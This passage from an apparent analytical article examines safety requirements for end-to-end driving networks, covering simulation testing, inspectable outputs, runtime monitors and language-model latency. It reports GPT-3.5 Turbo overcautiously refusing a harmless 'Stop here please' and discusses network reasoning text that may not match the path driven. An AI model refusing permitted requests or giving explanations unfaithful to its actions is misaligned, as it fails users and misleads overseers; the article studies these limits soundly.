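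1. They set a target of at most one failure in 20,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without a failure, or about 95,000 with one.
2. They collect driving that matches where customers will drive, then select the parts that involve intersections.
3. They rebuild the recorded scenes in a simulator and let the software drive through them. Replaying the recordings would not be enough, because a different path changes what the cameras see next and how other drivers react.
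4. Software flags possible failures and people review them.

The method works for any architecture, and developers can swap the driving software without changing the rest of the test. They can also alter the recorded scenes, for example by adding a vehicle that blocks the view. The altered scenes help find failures, but developers can't count them as ordinary driving hours because they no longer match how often each situation occurs on the road.

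Even in this short example, though, the requirement changes as it becomes more specific. The general requirement concerns collisions that may cause serious injury. The target limits traffic conflicts that are not "generally controllable", and the software that scores the simulations counts collisions above a certain severity. A car that kept forcing other drivers to brake hard could cause more conflicts than the target allows and still get a perfect score.

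The specific requirement is also only loosely tied to the general one. Topan and colleagues start from a limit of one fatality in 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours. If conflicts occur once in 20,000 hours, the car can stay within that limit only if no more than one conflict in 500 to 5,000 is fatal. A supervising driver may keep many conflicts from becoming fatal, but a Level 4 car would not have a supervising driver.

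Retraining is a bigger difficulty. After retraining Apollo's laser-scan network, developers can start by repeating the tests for that component. Retraining an end-to-end network can change any of the car's behaviour, so developers have to repeat all the tests. Simulation makes this practical, but developers may be tempted to reuse the same recordings and so tune the software to them. Topan and colleagues say their framework has to deal with such overfitting.

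Behaviour tests are also poor at finding groups of people whom the car endangers more than others. Topan and colleagues cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. SMIRK's problem with the construction worker was visible only because there were thousands of misses to sort by figure, and a test that ends after 60,000 hours without a collision provides no such data.

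### Requirements on outputs that people can inspect

Developers can recover some of that detail by training the network to output more than a path. Alpamayo, for example, also outputs the logic behind its decision, according to Electrek. Developers could also train the network to draw boxes around road users, then measure its recall as they would for any detector.

One of NVIDIA's example requirements is that a Level 4 car must be free from "camera obstacle perception errors relevant to lane changes", with at most one failure in 10,000 hours. This requirement can be applied to the perception system in a classical stack, but it can be applied to an end-to-end network only if the network also reports obstacles.

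The network's path need not depend on the boxes it draws. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters the network fails to draw a box around 100 pedestrians, and that its path endangers 100 pedestrians. If they are the same people, improving the boxes would probably make the driving safer, but if they are different people, the developers could perfect the boxes and the car would be just as dangerous. Recall is 99% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, developers could remove a pedestrian from a simulated scene and check whether the boxes and the path both change.

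Written reasoning has the same weakness. A network could output the text "slowing for the cyclist" with a path on which the car does not slow down. Topan and colleagues set no requirement on the reasoning and do not report how often it matches the path.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026) provides some related evidence. Researchers at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that lets people control a car by voice. One model transcribes the speech, and a language model then picks a driving command. The transcript is an intermediate output that anyone can read and score.

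The researchers spoke 30 instructions to each of four language models. In one run, the transcript of "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" was only "you", but the program still chose to stop. In another, an instruction about leaving a car park was transcribed in Welsh, and the program still chose the exit. The run with the most transcription errors (about 17% of words) matched a simple keyword rule most often, in 21 of 30 cases, while the run with the fewest errors (about 9%) matched it in 19.

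A difference of two cases means little, and Talk2Drive is not an end-to-end network. But the individual cases show that a program can score well on an intermediate output and act badly, or score badly and act well, even when it uses that output directly. This can happen more easily in an end-to-end network, where the path may not use the output at all. Inspectable outputs are therefore useful for investigating failures, but they are a weak basis for a safety requirement until developers have shown that the path depends on them.

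### Moving the requirement to a monitor

In the third approach, the classical stack, engineers leave the network largely unspecified and put the requirement on a monitor that checks it. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how well a simple monitor of this kind works on YOLOv4, an ordinary pedestrian detector, in a driving simulator.

The requirement was written in formal logic so that software could generate the monitor from it. If the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 metres, it must keep reporting that person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames until they leave the area. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

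The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, which included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The result also overstates the monitor's performance, because the researchers defined a failure by largely the same rule that the monitor checks.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the person as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians never applied. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that a real pedestrian must not be labelled a statue. The simulator has a record of which figures are real pedestrians. A car on the road has no such record, so its monitor could check the rule only if it had its own way of recognising people.

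An end-to-end network is harder to monitor because it gives the monitor no detections to check. The monitor can still reject a path that requires more braking than the tyres can deliver, but to reject a path that leads into a pedestrian, it needs the pedestrian's location. NVIDIA's classical stack gets this from its own perception software, which is an advantage over a monitor that relies on the network it checks.

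The two stacks are not fully independent. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car used only cameras and radar in a San Francisco demonstration, so frost or low sun could degrade the camera images for both stacks at once. The classical stack may also use machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report describes modular driving software with more than 20 neural networks. If the classical stack is similar, the developers still have to derive recall requirements for its detectors, which raises the same difficulties as the stop-sign and pedestrian examples. Its task can be narrower, though, because it has to recognise dangerous paths but doesn't have to find the best one.

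If the network proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours and the target for the car is once in 20,000, the second stack has to stop 19 dangerous paths out of 20. At the rate Yang and Wang measured, one would get through every 15,500 hours, which is not quite enough. If glare causes half of the dangerous paths and also blinds the second stack, one gets through at least every 2,000 hours, however well the stack performs the rest of the time.

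A monitor also saves developers little testing time unless they can provoke the network's failures in simulation or verify the monitor's rules without waiting for failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor stops at least 95% of dangerous paths, they need to collect 59 dangerous paths and find that it stopped every one. If the network produces one every 1,000 hours, this takes about 59,000 hours, almost as long as testing the whole car directly.

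Monitors are also limited by unnecessary interventions. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. One of NVIDIA's example targets is one unnecessary high-speed emergency braking per 10,000 hours.

A rule-based stack is also most likely to reject the network's output in unusual scenes, which are the reason for using an end-to-end network. For instance, a car may have to cross the centre line to get past a double-parked van. If the rules forbid this, the car is stuck, but if they allow exceptions, engineers have to specify when they apply, which is much harder than writing the original rule.

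Of the three answers, a second stack with its own perception is the most convincing for requirements that engineers can state simply, such as not driving into a detected obstacle. Engineers still need behaviour tests to show how often the network needs correcting and how often the correction works. For requirements that depend on interpreting a scene, such as obeying a police officer's gestures, the second stack would need much of the understanding that designers wanted the network to provide.

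### Slow answers and a refusal to stop

The York and Jaguar Land Rover researchers focused on two further problems that language models add, latency and value alignment. Latency is the time between an instruction and the response. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. The researchers built a safety argument around delayed steering and concluded that neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 yet offers a complete solution for language models.

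Their timings for Talk2Drive include transcription, except where noted:

| Language model | Mean response | Longest response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105 s |

A latency requirement is fairly easy to derive from stopping distance. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If it has to stop for something 30 metres away, it has the other 18 metres, or about 1.3 seconds, to react. None of the four models met that limit even on average. A faster language model would not be enough, because transcription alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average. The limit has to apply to the slowest response, not the mean, since the car may need to stop during that response.

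The test ran general-purpose models on a laptop, and newer or smaller ones may be much faster. A model like Alpamayo also doesn't wait for someone to speak. But the requirement itself poses no special problem, because "1.3 seconds" has an exact definition, unlike "pedestrian", and a simple timer can hand control to a second stack when the network is late.

Value alignment is much harder to turn into a requirement. When one of the researchers said "Stop here please", the transcript was correct, but GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The researchers attribute this to overrefusal, a tendency to decline harmless requests. A developer could not safely require the car to obey every instruction to stop, because stopping in the middle lane of a motorway would be dangerous and the car should refuse. The requirement therefore has to depend on the traffic, which again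 raises the problem of specifying what the car must recognise.

Testers also need to know the right answer before they can count mistakes. In the Talk2Drive study, the models' outputs matched the keyword rule's in 57% to 70% of cases, but the rule is not a reliable standard. It maps "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, and all four models produced the same result. The researchers therefore treat the percentages as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

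ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment. It suggests methods such as adversarial testing, an ethical framework, a written specification of values, and reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers. The researchers point out that reward modelling is expensive and is normally done by the company that develops the model. A written specification often consists of plain-text instructions to the model, and nobody has shown that this method is reliable enough for a safety-critical system.

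A carmaker that trains its own end-to-end network can no longer set requirements for a separate detector, but it can still decide what goes into the training data. If it buys a general-purpose language model, it loses control of the data as well. It can't ensure that the training examples include British crossings or leave out drivers who pass school buses, and the supplier may change the model without consulting the carmaker.
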